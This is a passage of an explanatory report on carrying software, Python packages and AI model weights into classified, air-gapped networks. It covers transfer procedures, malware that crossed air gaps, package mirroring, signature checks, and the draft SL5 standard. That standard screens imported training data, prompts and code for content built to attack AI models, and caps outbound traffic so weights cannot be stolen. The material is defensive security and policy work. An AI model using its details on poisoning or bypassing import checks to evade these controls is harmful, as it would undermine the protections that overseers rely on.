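However, the agent's responsibility is narrow. The authorization form deals almost entirely with exports. The agent accepts responsibility for following the procedure and labeling media from classified systems, and the security officer certifies that the agent knows the classification guides. Nobody certifies that the agent can evaluate a Python package. A second person would help catch a wrong file or a skipped scan, but would be no more likely than the agent to spot a well-hidden flaw in the code.

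DCSA also treated installing software as a separate step from carrying it in. Every user of a contractor's classified system had to promise to get the security manager's permission before adding software. A researcher may therefore have to wait to use a package even after an agent has delivered it correctly.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

A delivery to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, shows this route working well. On January 30, 2025, the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It said it would move Venado to a classified network, where its researchers would share the machine with colleagues from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening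 America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* to review uses selectively and to provide safety advice from researchers with security clearances.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of the company's o3 model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026).

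Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Vox reported that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August so they could also use it for weapons work. In a release dated August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado was "now running" o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year". That wording could describe a move in early August, but it more naturally suggests an earlier one.

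Whether the delivery is an example of carrying weights into a classified network depends on when Venado moved there. If it moved before May, the briefcases carried the weights across the classification boundary. If it moved in August, as Vox reported, the laboratory loaded the weights onto Venado while it was less restricted and later moved the whole supercomputer to the classified network with the model on it. Few organizations could import a model that way. Vox also reported that the move cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using Venado.

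According to both accounts, o3 was in classified use by the end of August 2025. That was about seven months after the agreement, three to four months after the delivery, and a little over four months after OpenAI released it publicly.

The escort protected OpenAI as well as the laboratory. OpenAI does not publish o3's weights, and anyone who copied them could have run the model without the company's permission. Locks and guards made the weights harder to steal or tamper with on the journey. The laboratory also received the files directly from their maker, so it had little reason to doubt their origin. Neither account describes how the laboratory verified or scanned the weights when they arrived.

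The delivery is good evidence that people can hand-carry a leading AI model to a classified site, but it was an unusual import. It had one supplier, one product, and a customer important enough for the supplier to send someone in person. No one will hand-deliver each new version of an ordinary package, such as a plotting library, so the data transfer agent has to download it from a public site, where the authors may be strangers, and repeat the procedure for every update.

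### The 2008 infection and the two bans

The best-known failure of removable media happened on US military networks in 2008, when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious program copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through unclassified and classified systems. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described the incident in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and said a foreign intelligence agency had put the program on the drive. *Wired* reported at the time that some people involved in the cleanup doubted it was a deliberate foreign attack.

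The air gap could stop the program only if no drive moved between the networks, and people moved drives all the time because it was the easiest way to share files. In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned removable media such as flash drives from military networks. It allowed limited use again in February 2010, but only of government-owned devices and only where no better option existed.

A second ban addressed the opposite problem, people copying data out of classified networks. On November 27, 2010, US Cyber Command ordered units to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet immediately. ITA's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, an Army notice about the order, said that unauthorized transfers "routinely" occurred on classified networks and gave insiders a way to steal information. The next day, WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning,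 an Army intelligence analyst, had copied from SIPRNet.

The first ban was meant to keep malicious programs out of the network. The second was meant to stop secrets from leaving, and an import can comply with it fully because the high-side machine only has to read a disc. The second ban remains in a modified form. The 2026 checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer requires writing to removable media to be off by default on every machine connected to SIPRNet. It also requires the authorizing official to approve each person who may transfer data from the network, the security manager to keep a list of those people, and the site to have written procedures.

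### Malware built for isolated networks

Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Like the 2008 infection, it spread on USB drives, though not only on them. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant without needing to send anything back, so checking drives only on their way out would not have prevented the damage.

*Jumping the air gap* (2021), by Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz of the security company ESET, reviews the 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools that attackers had built to reach isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Academics have shown that a compromised computer can also leak data through sound, light or radio signals, but the review found no real attack that relied on those methods. In 2024 ESET reported that another group, GoldenJackal, had used USB drives to steal files from isolated government systems in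 Europe.

These counts are strong evidence that attackers use removable media to cross air gaps, but weaker evidence about the risk of the official procedure. Researchers can only count attacks that someone discovered and published, and nobody knows how many safe transfers there were over the same years. Many of the attacks also relied on people using the same drives on both networks, which the US rules forbid. A site where named agents carry government-owned media that never go back to the original network is much harder to attack than an office where everyone has a flash drive.

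This method still has a weak point on the low side, where the agent copies files onto the media. If the computer used for copying connects to the internet, an attacker may control it. The attacker could then swap a file during copying and falsify the displayed hash, so staff should check the publisher's signature on a separate computer.

### Write-once discs, scanning stations and closed ports

Defenders have an answer to each of these attacks, though each answer leaves something open.

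Write-once discs are the most convincing option. Once the agent finalizes a disc, no high-side program can write stolen files to it. This prevents attacks in which the same drive carries malware in and secrets out. But the disc can still carry a malicious package in, and a 140 GB checkpoint doesn't fit on even the largest common Blu-ray disc, so staff must split it across several discs or use a drive. Drives with a hardware write-protect switch can help, if the switch works and the agent remembers to set it.

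**Scanning stations** keep a suspicious disc away from working machines until software has examined it. Because the station is not on a network, malware that takes it over has no direct way to spread. It could still infect the next disc inserted, so staff need to restore the station to a clean state regularly. The station also needs up-to-date virus definitions, which someone must carry in on more media. Even with current definitions, its scanners miss the same things as a guard's scanners.

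**Closed ports** stop casual use. According to the Department of National Defence's *Phasing Out USB Storage use* (2025), the Canadian military permits only USB storage devices that it has registered centrally and monitors, and its systems automatically block all others. That would have stopped an ordinary employee's drive from spreading an infection like the one in 2008. But the import route needs at least one working port, and an attacker will target that exception. The people with exceptions also need monitoring. CNSS recommends weekly checks for unusually large transfers in the records of data written to removable devices, and the Department of the Air Force (2025) requires random entry and exit inspections every quarter at rooms that hold large volumes of classified information.

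All of this takes staff time. In its manual, DCSA described transfers by hand between security domains as slow and laborious, and warned that shortcuts and untrained users had compromised secrets. DISA calls disc burning "cumbersome" in Mohseni (2025), *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, although the agency was promoting an automated replacement. The rule limiting the number of agents makes each one easier to hold to account, but it also means a sick agent or a busy week can delay everyone's imports.

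CNSS argued in the foreword to its 2010 policy that the essential problem was networks that by default could not stop malicious code from running, rather than the media itself. The policy therefore required agencies to block programs from starting automatically when someone inserts a drive, and to restrict which software a computer may run. Those controls work well against a program nobody asked for, but much less well against a Trojan horse inside a Python package that a researcher requested, the security manager approved and the agent delivered intact, because the researcher will run it on purpose.

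## The case for automated pipelines that check where software came from

A research team can't learn much from a guard or a data transfer agent about who compiled a Python package, or from what source code. Many software engineers would rather have evidence of that than a clean scan. They also think that instead of people handling imports one at a time, an automated pipeline should do it. This is a chain of programs that fetches each file, checks its origin, sends it to the high side and publishes it there. People would write the rules and deal with the exceptions.

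Supporters of these pipelines first argue that networks that rarely import software keep running packages whose flaws have already been published and fixed elsewhere. Sonatype, which sells tools for disconnected networks, estimates in a sponsored article, *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, that a fix arrives within days at a site with weekly transfers but can take three months where transfers are exceptional. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but a fix can't arrive before the next transfer.

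Weekly imports are practical only if each check takes little effort. If an official has to approve every file in a library and all its direct and indirect dependencies, either the queue grows or the official starts approving files without reading them.

Checking a package's signed build record can stop a malicious file that no scanner recognizes. An attacker can test a malicious file against commercial scanners before releasing it, and keep changing it until none of them detects it. A signed build record is harder to get around. The service that builds the package creates the record, which names the source repository, the code version and the procedure that produced the file. An attacker who uploads a poisoned package with a stolen password can't forge that record without also controlling the build service or its signing identity.

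US policy has moved toward this view. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), took effect in September 2026 and requires machine-readable evidence of composition, build integrity and security for all software on the department's networks. It exempts software developed with research and early prototype budgets until that software goes into acquisition or operational use. A research team's own code may therefore be exempt, but it is less clear that the public packages it imports are.

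### Copying a public repository

Programmers usually install Python packages with a program called pip. Pip gets a list of a project's files from a package index, then downloads the one that suits the computer. The default index is the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python software. An internal mirror on the high side responds to the same requests in the same format, so researchers only have to point pip at a different address.

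Site operators can build such a mirror with bandersnatch, an open-source program that copies PyPI. bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration* describes features meant for offline networks, which fit together like this:

1. The first run on the low side downloads the index pages and package files for every project the site wants.
2. PyPI numbers its changes, so later runs can fetch only what is new.
3. Each run writes a list of the files it created or updated.
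4. Staff copy the listed files to a drive or send them to a diode, in 100 MB pieces if necessary.
5. The high side adds them to its own copy.

By default, each run overwrites the previous list. If Tuesday's transfer fails and nobody notices before Wednesday's run, the high side may lack Tuesday's files until someone compares the two copies. A failed transfer is easy to miss with a diode, because nothing confirms delivery. An optional setting adds the time to each list's name, which preserves the earlier lists but doesn't alert anyone to the failure.

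A complete copy of PyPI saves researchers from requesting packages, but it is very large. PyPI has grown from around 100,000 projects in 2017 to more than 800,000, according to *Removing never-accessed files* (2026), a notice from piwheels, which builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers. A complete copy also includes any malicious package that PyPI hasn't yet removed.

Most of the alternatives involve filters. bandersnatch's *Mirror filtering* lists ways to admit only named projects, or to leave out files for Windows or for old versions of Python. Operators can also exclude any project above a chosen size, but this may exclude machine-learning libraries, which are among the largest on PyPI. If a project later grows past the limit, it stops receiving updates until the operator notices and makes an exception. Another filter keeps only the latest few releases of each project. According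 to the documentation, this can break requirements, since one package may need an older version of another.

Container images need a different kind of server, called a registry. It stores the layers of each image and a manifest, a short file that lists them. The pipeline copies an image from a public registry to one on the high side. If the high side already has some of the layers, only the missing ones need to cross.

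### Removing what the public repository has withdrawn

Deleting a package from a mirror is harder than adding one. A user of bandersnatch, a program for mirroring PyPI, reported that on March 6 a mirror copied a malicious package, *tohoku-tus-iot-automation*. By the next day the program had detected that PyPI no longer had the package, but it stayed on the mirror until March 18, when the operations team found it during other work and deleted it by hand.

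That mirror had an internet connection. A mirror on a classified network doesn't, so notice of the removal also has to be transferred to it, and bandersnatch's list of new and changed files isn't designed to include that. The high side needs a separate signed list of files to delete or block. Deleting a package from the mirror also doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

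Authors sometimes withdraw harmless packages, so a mirror that automatically deleted every withdrawn package would break the work of anyone who relied on the harmless ones. CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's national computer emergency team, notes that the removal of one small package, left-pad, caused enormous problems for other JavaScript projects. PyPI has several measures milder than deletion. An author can "yank" a release, which hides it from ordinary installations but leaves it available to projects that name that exact version. Administrators can also quarantine a whole project while they investigate.

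A high-side mirror could follow the same distinction by blocking malicious files at once and keeping the ones whose authors merely lost interest, but somebody has to supply the reason for each removal. Kern (2026), in *Important Bioconductor Mirror Information*, told mirror operators that Bioconductor, a repository of biology software, would notify them of packages withdrawn for violations, which they would have to remove manually.

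### Lock files and digests

A researcher who runs a program today and again in six months may get different package versions, because new releases have appeared. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package the program depends on, directly or indirectly, usually with a hash for each file.

MLflow's *Secure Installs*, instructions for installing a program that tracks machine-learning experiments, shows how to make a file listing every required package and its SHA-256 hashes. The user writes one line naming MLflow and the version they want. A tool called pip-compile then works out all the dependencies and writes the file.

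pip's *Secure installs* explains how the installer then uses the file. Once any package has a hash, every package must have one by default, and each version must be exact. If a dependency is missing from the file, the installation ends with an error. The rule is strict because an attacker needs only one unchecked package. A hash that the index itself supplies doesn't satisfy it, since an attacker there could swap both.

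A lock file alone doesn't prevent pip from choosing source code and running the package's build script. The documentation recommends a second setting that permits only prebuilt packages such as wheels. Users of pip 26.2 and later can also turn off the rule that every package needs a hash, so a site that depends on this rule should check whether it has been turned off.

Container images can also be requested by tag or by digest. A tag such as "latest" is a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. A digest is the hash of the image's manifest, which lists the hashes of the image's parts, so it always identifies the same image, whichever registry supplies it. A public image often has a top-level manifest that points to separate versions for Intel and Arm processors, each with its own digest. If the pipeline copies only the Arm version, requests for the top-level digest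 will fail.

Locking a bad file preserves it as reliably as a good one. Kamil Mankowski, writing for CERT.at, published a test package, locked it with the package manager uv, and removed it from the index. uv still installed it, because the lock file stored a direct link to a file that PyPI hadn't deleted. The same behavior protected some users of a real package, umap, after its author removed it and someone else took over the name and uploaded a package with the same version number. Users with old lock files still got the legitimate file, which was downloaded more than 1,000 times in early 2026. A developer who made a new lock file during the takeover could have locked in the impostor's file.

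### Checking a signature without the internet

Many public projects sign their files with Sigstore, an open-source system that avoids long-lived private keys. When a build service signs a file, Sigstore gives it a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The person checking the file specifies who should have signed it. In Sigstore's example of a Java library, the check confirms that GitHub's build service signed the file on behalf of the expected source repository.

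That check normally downloads a "trusted root", a file containing the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. notmyidea's *How to verify downloaded cosign signatures* (2025), by a developer who wanted to check container images offline, criticizes the tools for being designed mainly for online use. They can work offline if staff import the right files. GitHub's *verify attestations offline* lists four: the checking program, the software itself, its bundle of signed evidence, and the trusted root. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* gives a similar procedure for container images.

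The trusted root gradually goes out of date. Sigstore typically replaces its keys a few times a year, and files signed with the new keys fail the check until the high side gets a new root. Staff will notice this quickly because legitimate files stop working. But GitHub warns that an offline user has no way of knowing when a key has been revoked, so if Sigstore revokes a stolen key, the high side would continue to accept whatever the thief signed with it.

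The high side also needs to check the new root. Petrov (2026) describes the kind of update repository that distributes it, in which separate metadata files list the name, size and hash of every file. If the high side imports this metadata with the root, it can confirm that it has received the right one.

Some shortcuts give up part of the protection. Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, tells air-gapped customers to skip the check against the public log, using an option whose name begins with "insecure". Customers still verify the signer's identity, but they no longer confirm that the signature appears in the log, where others could spot a fraudulent one.

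More simply, the low side can check all the public signatures while online, then sign the approved files with the site's own private key. The high side needs only the matching public key. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* includes a command for checking a locally saved image this way. This arrangement makes the private key extremely valuable, so the site should keep it in dedicated hardware, away from the computers that download files.

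Signatures on files are no use if the recipients can't check them. A user named staf tried to verify images from the Defense Department's own container repository but got an error that an unknown authority had signed the certificate. Adding the supplied certificates to the computer didn't help. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a researcher who needs the image that day may be tempted to skip the check.

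### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions. Its main use is after someone discovers a flaw in a component, when staff can identify which programs at the site contain it, though an SBOM doesn't make the files themselves safer. Without one, staff would have to search every layer of a container image that holds hundreds of packages.

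A program on a connected network can compare SBOMs with public lists of vulnerabilities every day, but on a classified network, someone has to import those lists first. Sonatype proposes sending signed vulnerability data through the same channel as the software, so that operators can recheck everything already on the classified network. This matters because researchers can discover a serious vulnerability in a package months after it was imported, even if the package hasn't changed.

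An SBOM with gaps can give false reassurance, so a clean scan report is not proof that software is free of known flaws. Sonatype, which has a product to sell, describes a scan of open-source flight-control software that found no problems in the parts that went into the finished program. A third of those parts had no usable version number, so the scanner could not have matched them to flaws that affect particular versions.

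The Defense Department's 2026 instruction requires SBOMs to include third-party components and everything those components depend on. It leaves the detailed evidence formats to the department's chief information officer. It also directs authorizing officials to accept standard evidence from one another so that they don't repeat assessments. If officials accept each other's evidence, an SBOM and build record made for one enclave could speed up approval in another.

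### Importing one library

Suppose a researcher on a Secret network wants a library for analysing graphs. The high-side machines run Linux on Arm processors, with Python 3.12 and version 12.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. The staff who prepare imports have ordinary Intel machines with Python 3.13. (The library and its numbers are invented.)

The low side needs to know what the high side already has. A list exported from the high side would have to go through the strict rules for outgoing files, so the low side keeps its own record of everything it has sent. The import then goes as follows:

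1. A resolver on the low side works out the dependency closure for Arm, Python 3.12 and CUDA 12.8. It finds 14 packages, nine of which are already on the high-side mirror.
2. The pipeline downloads the other five as wheels, checks their hashes and any publisher signatures, and scans them for malware and known flaws.
3. It installs the full set on a low-side test machine with the same hardware and software as the high side.
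4. It writes an SBOM, a lock file and a numbered list of the files with their hashes, then signs the list.
5. The bundle crosses through a guard or on media.
6. The high side checks the signature, recomputes every hash, and uses the bundle's number to see whether an earlier one is missing.
7. It adds the packages to the internal index, and the researcher installs the library with pip as usual.

The third step takes extra equipment, and a team in a hurry may skip it. But an import can easily go wrong because of a file's name. The main wheel in this example might be:

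`examplegraph-2.4-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_aarch64.whl`

The first "cp312" means the standard version of Python 3.12, and the second means the compiled code uses that version's binary interface. The last part means Linux on a 64-bit Arm processor, with version 2.28 or later of a basic system library. On an Intel machine, pip would by default download a wheel ending in `x86_64`. Even if that file passed every scan and had a valid signature, pip on the high side would not install it.

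| Mistake on the low side | Result on the high side |
|---|---|
| Wheel for Intel instead of Arm | pip finds no usable file and stops |
| Wheel for Python 3.13 only | pip finds no usable file and stops |
| Wheel that needs a newer system library | pip finds no usable file and stops |
| One of the five packages left out | pip stops at the missing dependency and installs nothing |
| Right wheel, but its hash isn't in the lock file | pip rejects the file and stops |
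| Wheel built for the wrong CUDA version | pip may install it, and the program fails when it tries to use the GPU |

In the first four cases, pip reports that it "could not find a version that satisfies the requirement". StableBuild's page *syndrilla 2025.7.24* shows the same message for a release its author had deleted, so the researcher may not be able to tell a wrong file from a withdrawn one. The CUDA mistake is worse because the standard tags don't describe the GPU library, so the installation appears to succeed. The researcher might then spend a day looking for the fault in their own code.

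In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Authors can no longer add a wheel for a new version of Python to an old release. The change should affect few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a Python 3.14 wheel that late. But a classified site that upgrades Python may find that its approved version of a package has no matching wheel. It then has to import a newer release or build the old one from source.

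### DISA's link between IL5 and IL6

DISA runs Citadel, a "software factory" that connects automated software development to a cross-domain solution. A software factory is a set of shared tools for writing, building, testing and delivering programs. DISA began the work around 2020 because much of its command-and-control software was on SIPRNet, where no software factory served the whole department. AFCEA's *Making DevSecOps More Available*, a report on a panel of DISA engineers, says that Citadel has 20 to 25 tools and full authority to operate at IL5 and IL6.

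In June 2025, Mohseni announced that DISA had approval to use an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cross-domain solution between Citadel's IL5 and IL6 sides. The solution replaced manual processes such as burning CDs. Mohseni said it was secure and faster, and would particularly help DISA's software developers. The agency offered it to teams of any size.

The service is probably AWS Diode, though DISA didn't name it. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes Diode as a cloud service that moves data between security domains. A customer places files in ordinary AWS storage, and software can start the transfer without anyone logging in. That would suit a pipeline well, because the program that builds and signs a bundle could also send it. AWS's list of approved services, *DoD CC SRG*, shows Diode as authorized at IL4, IL5 and IL6.

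Mohseni gave no figures for file sizes, daily volume or delivery time, and DISA doesn't appear to have published any since. The approval shows that US officials will accept an automated cloud link between unclassified and Secret development environments, but not whether the link can carry a 140 GB checkpoint or how long packages wait for approval. A public package also has to reach the IL5 side first, under whatever rules apply there.

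The DISA engineers on AFCEA's panel thought their remaining problems were mostly about people. One said the paperwork for approving changes slowed development, and the department had no standard for which code changes required it. The agency also lacked staff to run its tools, so project managers had to pay for their own. Matthew Palmer, the chief engineer for DISA's command-and-control portfolio, described a Carnegie Mellon study that found managers who felt they personally had to approve every release, but no technical problems.

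### When a valid signature is on a bad file

Supporters accept that a signed file can still be harmful, but they think knowing its origin makes its safety easier to judge. A site can assess a project once and then accept its later releases with less work, whereas scanning has to start over with each file. This works only while the project remains trustworthy, because the signatures will still be valid if a maintainer turns malicious or hands the project to someone who is.

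An attacker who controls the builder poses a more serious problem. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its network-management software, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the result. In *Offline, Not Off-Guard*, another Sonatype article, Tapley uses the attack to argue for repositories of scanned, signed and approved components. But a signature check alone would have passed the SolarWinds update.

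AI developers faced a similar threat in March 2026, when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular library for calling many AI models through one interface, and another package, Telnyx. PyPI traces both compromises to the projects' automated workflows, which used a security scanner called Trivy through a reference that could change, instead of naming one exact version. If an attacker in such a case steals a password and uploads a file directly, a provenance check can show that the usual workflow didn't build it. But the malicious file can have a genuine build record if the attacker changes the workflow itself.

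The best defense against a compromised builder is to build the software again somewhere else. If a project supports reproducible builds, anyone who uses the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. A site can then compare its own file with the published one. The site would need an explanation for any difference before importing the software, and an attacker could avoid causing a difference only by compromising both builders in the same way. The Defense Department's instruction lists support for reproducible builds among the factors to consider when choosing outside software.

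Rebuilding large machine-learning libraries takes a lot of computation because they contain so much compiled GPU code, and a small difference in tools can change the output. Even a harmless rebuild can produce a file whose hash doesn't match the one in the lock file. Developers discussing pip described Raspberry Pi users whose installations of Certbot, a program for managing website certificates, failed because they received wheels with unexpected hashes. A site that builds its own wheels has to put its own hashes in the lock file. Rebuilding also doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source.

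### When the pipeline spreads a mistake

Automation can also carry a bad release into every enclave overnight. With discs, a busy agent might not transfer the release until someone else had reported the problem. The usual remedy is to delay new releases deliberately. bandersnatch can filter releases by upload time, according to a copy of its change log published by Safety CLI, so an operator can set a minimum age for new releases. A one-week delay would have kept out *tohoku-tus-iot-automation*, which PyPI removed within about a day of the mirror copying it.

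A two-week delay should also ensure that a mirror receives a release's complete set of files, since PyPI now closes releases to new files after 14 days, though it advises users not to rely on this yet. But a fixed delay holds back security fixes too, so the pipeline needs a faster route for urgent ones, and attackers may try to make their releases look urgent. Waiting also works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime.

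Pipelines can also limit the damage in other ways, for example by publishing each update to one test enclave before the others. But a mistake in the rules is harder to contain. If someone adds the wrong project to the approved list, the pipeline will import every future release of that project without human review.

That makes approving the rules the most important human decision. Under "policy as code", officials agree on conditions that a program can test, such as a valid signature, a complete lock file, a minimum age and no known severe flaw. Files that meet the conditions go through, and a person reviews the rest. Palmer wanted DISA to divide the work this way, with leaders controlling "approved processes" instead of every release.

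*ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026), the Army's own news story, reports that a US Army Cyber Command platform cut the time for security approvals from months to a couple of hours. This figure covers the approval of applications, not their transfer to a classified network. A wider Department of Defense review found that automated development sped up delivery but had to overcome "bureaucratic inertia" in the processes around it.

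Checks on public packages will be harder to automate. The 2026 instruction requires a detailed review of each non-trivial open-source component, covering who controls the project, how carefully its maintainers examine changes, its license terms, and possible foreign influence. Programs can collect some of that information, but a person has to judge whether an anonymous maintainer with a good record is an acceptable risk. A new library with 14 packages in its dependency closure could need 14 such judgments, although reviews of later releases should go faster.

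## Where AI research should sit: outside the boundary or inside it

The number of such judgments depends on how much research people do on the high side. Under current US policy, companies do most AI research outside classified networks, and the government imports their finished models. A group of security specialists has drafted a standard for the opposite arrangement, in which a company moves its most advanced research onto an isolated network.

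The first plan protects classified information on government networks, while the second protects a company's own models and methods on a network that may hold no classified information. But the second plan uses many of the government's rules, and its researchers would face the same import problem.

### Bringing in finished models

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may customize or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum gave them 120 days to update their purchasing so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

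Two other provisions of the memorandum affect imports directly. The first requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An air gap already meets much of this requirement, because someone has to approve each replacement model as an import to the high side, whereas a vendor can replace a model on the internet overnight. The second orders joint exchanges for AI data and models that several enclaves can use, which could spare some of them a separate import.

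The Defense Department had already reached agreements with eight companies in May 2026 for IL6 and IL7 networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, whose models were the first on the department's classified systems, is not among them. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", the standard at the center of the department's dispute with Anthropic, as Federal News Network reported.

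*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that another official, James Mazol, said the department would extend frontier models (the most capable available) to SIPRNet, the Top Secret network JWICS and special access programs.

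Under this plan, a delivery contains roughly the following:

- the weights, with small files that describe the model's structure and how it divides text into pieces
- the serving software, which loads the weights and answers users' requests, usually in a container image with the libraries for the GPUs
- test questions and expected answers, so that staff can confirm that the model behaves as it did on the low side
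- later updates, which are either new models or fixes to the serving software

The serving software can fail on a classified network if it depends on internet downloads. *The disconnected pipeline*, a practitioner's paper on offline machine learning, describes common container images that fail because they try to fetch operating-system packages online. A site has to mirror those packages too, or build a complete image before the transfer. Some popular libraries also try to download model weights when a program starts, so staff have to point them to a local copy.

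The plan takes more work if the network has to keep models from several suppliers current. If five companies each release a new model every two months, and each checkpoint takes up 2 TB, one network needs 30 deliveries and 60 TB a year. A second network at another classification needs the same again. The department also has a 30-day target for deploying new models, which leaves little room to skip releases. Still, 30 deliveries from known companies are few enough to schedule, and staff could handle each one individually, as they did when OpenAI's weights went to Los Alamos.

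### What a team can still do with an imported model

A team on the high side can test the model on classified problems, connect it to classified databases, and build agents that use the model. If the team has the weights, it can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. An analyst's office might fine-tune on years of its own Secret reports, which it could not send to the company that made the model.

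*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Palantir and Nvidia product that lets agencies run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Companies with closed models may be less willing to allow this. The department's announcement of the eight agreements doesn't mention fine-tuning.

A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so weights fine-tuned on Secret reports should presumably be Secret too. The fine-tuned model can't go back to the company, and the team has to fine-tune again when the company's next model arrives. The team needs training software as well as serving software, and probably a few more packages each time it tries a new method. But it doesn't have to import the bulky extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter, because the high-side computers produce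 them.

Those computers are in short supply. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department didn't have enough computing capacity for all the AI that people were building into its systems. More capacity is planned. The June memorandum calls for high-security AI computing facilities, and Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside accredited classified data centers.

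### Moving frontier research inside an air gap

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five security levels that the research organization RAND introduced in 2024. It describes security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Their draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI companies and former government officials.

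The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to move their research now. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as suitable buildings and chips.

Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. According to the draft, a frontier model at that stage will earn more through research inside the company than through sales to customers. This matters because a company that depends on selling access to its best model can hardly put that model behind an air gap. But the timing may not work. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, predicts that on the default path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

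In this design, researchers write code and run experiments on an outer network, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers protecting each link between them. The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning and running those models all happen there. Each enclave must fit within one physical facility.

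A hardware limit on the enclave's outgoing traffic is meant to make theft impractical even if every other defense fails. The draft doesn't specify a rate. For example, a 2 TB checkpoint (16 trillion bits) would take about four and a half hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower link could still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough for many useful answers. The draft acknowledges that the method works only while a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

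Anything above the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. That would severely restrict training one model across several sites, because the usual methods require the sites to repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model. The draft suggests, as speculation, that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, carried on drives.

### The draft's rules for incoming code and data

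The limit applies to what leaves an enclave. For material coming from outside, the draft's controls set out a different process:

1. All external data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated tools screen it for content meant to attack AI models. This covers anything a model might take as input, including training data, test sets, prompts, code and configuration files.
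3. Whatever passes may enter the SL5 Network. The tools quarantine anything they flag or can't process.
4. People review the quarantined items, or a sample of them, and decide whether to release or reject them.

The draft's overview makes the process sound stricter, because it describes data waiting in staging until it has been through both automated detection and human review. But under the detailed controls, people review only quarantined data. A poisoned file that the tools miss would enter without anyone looking at it, and the draft says today's tools are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

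Reviewing everything would be impractical at the scale of AI training. Suppose a company imports 10 billion web pages and the tools wrongly flag one in 10,000. Reviewers would have to clear a million harmless pages, which is about nine years of work for one person at a minute per page. This may be why the draft allows sampling. The draft also requires the company to record which version of the screening tools checked each item, so that staff can rescan old imports when the tools improve.

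To run in a Weight Enclave, software must also be tested, cryptographically signed and on an approved list, and the AI chips there must reject unsigned code. Researchers may not code interactively in the enclave, typing commands and seeing the results immediately. The rules are looser on the outer network, where experiments written by AI models can run without full human review as long as they stay in confined environments with few privileges.

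The draft standard covers little of what companies need for ordinary software imports. It has no rules for internal mirrors or dependency closures, and it doesn't specify how often to review the list of approved software. Its supply-chain controls deal mainly with hardware. A company that adopted it would still have to build something like the pipelines that copy PyPI, check signatures and test each wheel.

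Thiergart and colleagues list larger problems they haven't solved. They don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist a state attacker, or whether suitable AI chips will be ready in time. They also question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings, whereas a government official must accept the risk of a classified system. The draft leaves open how much assurance self-certification provides.

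### What each plan would import

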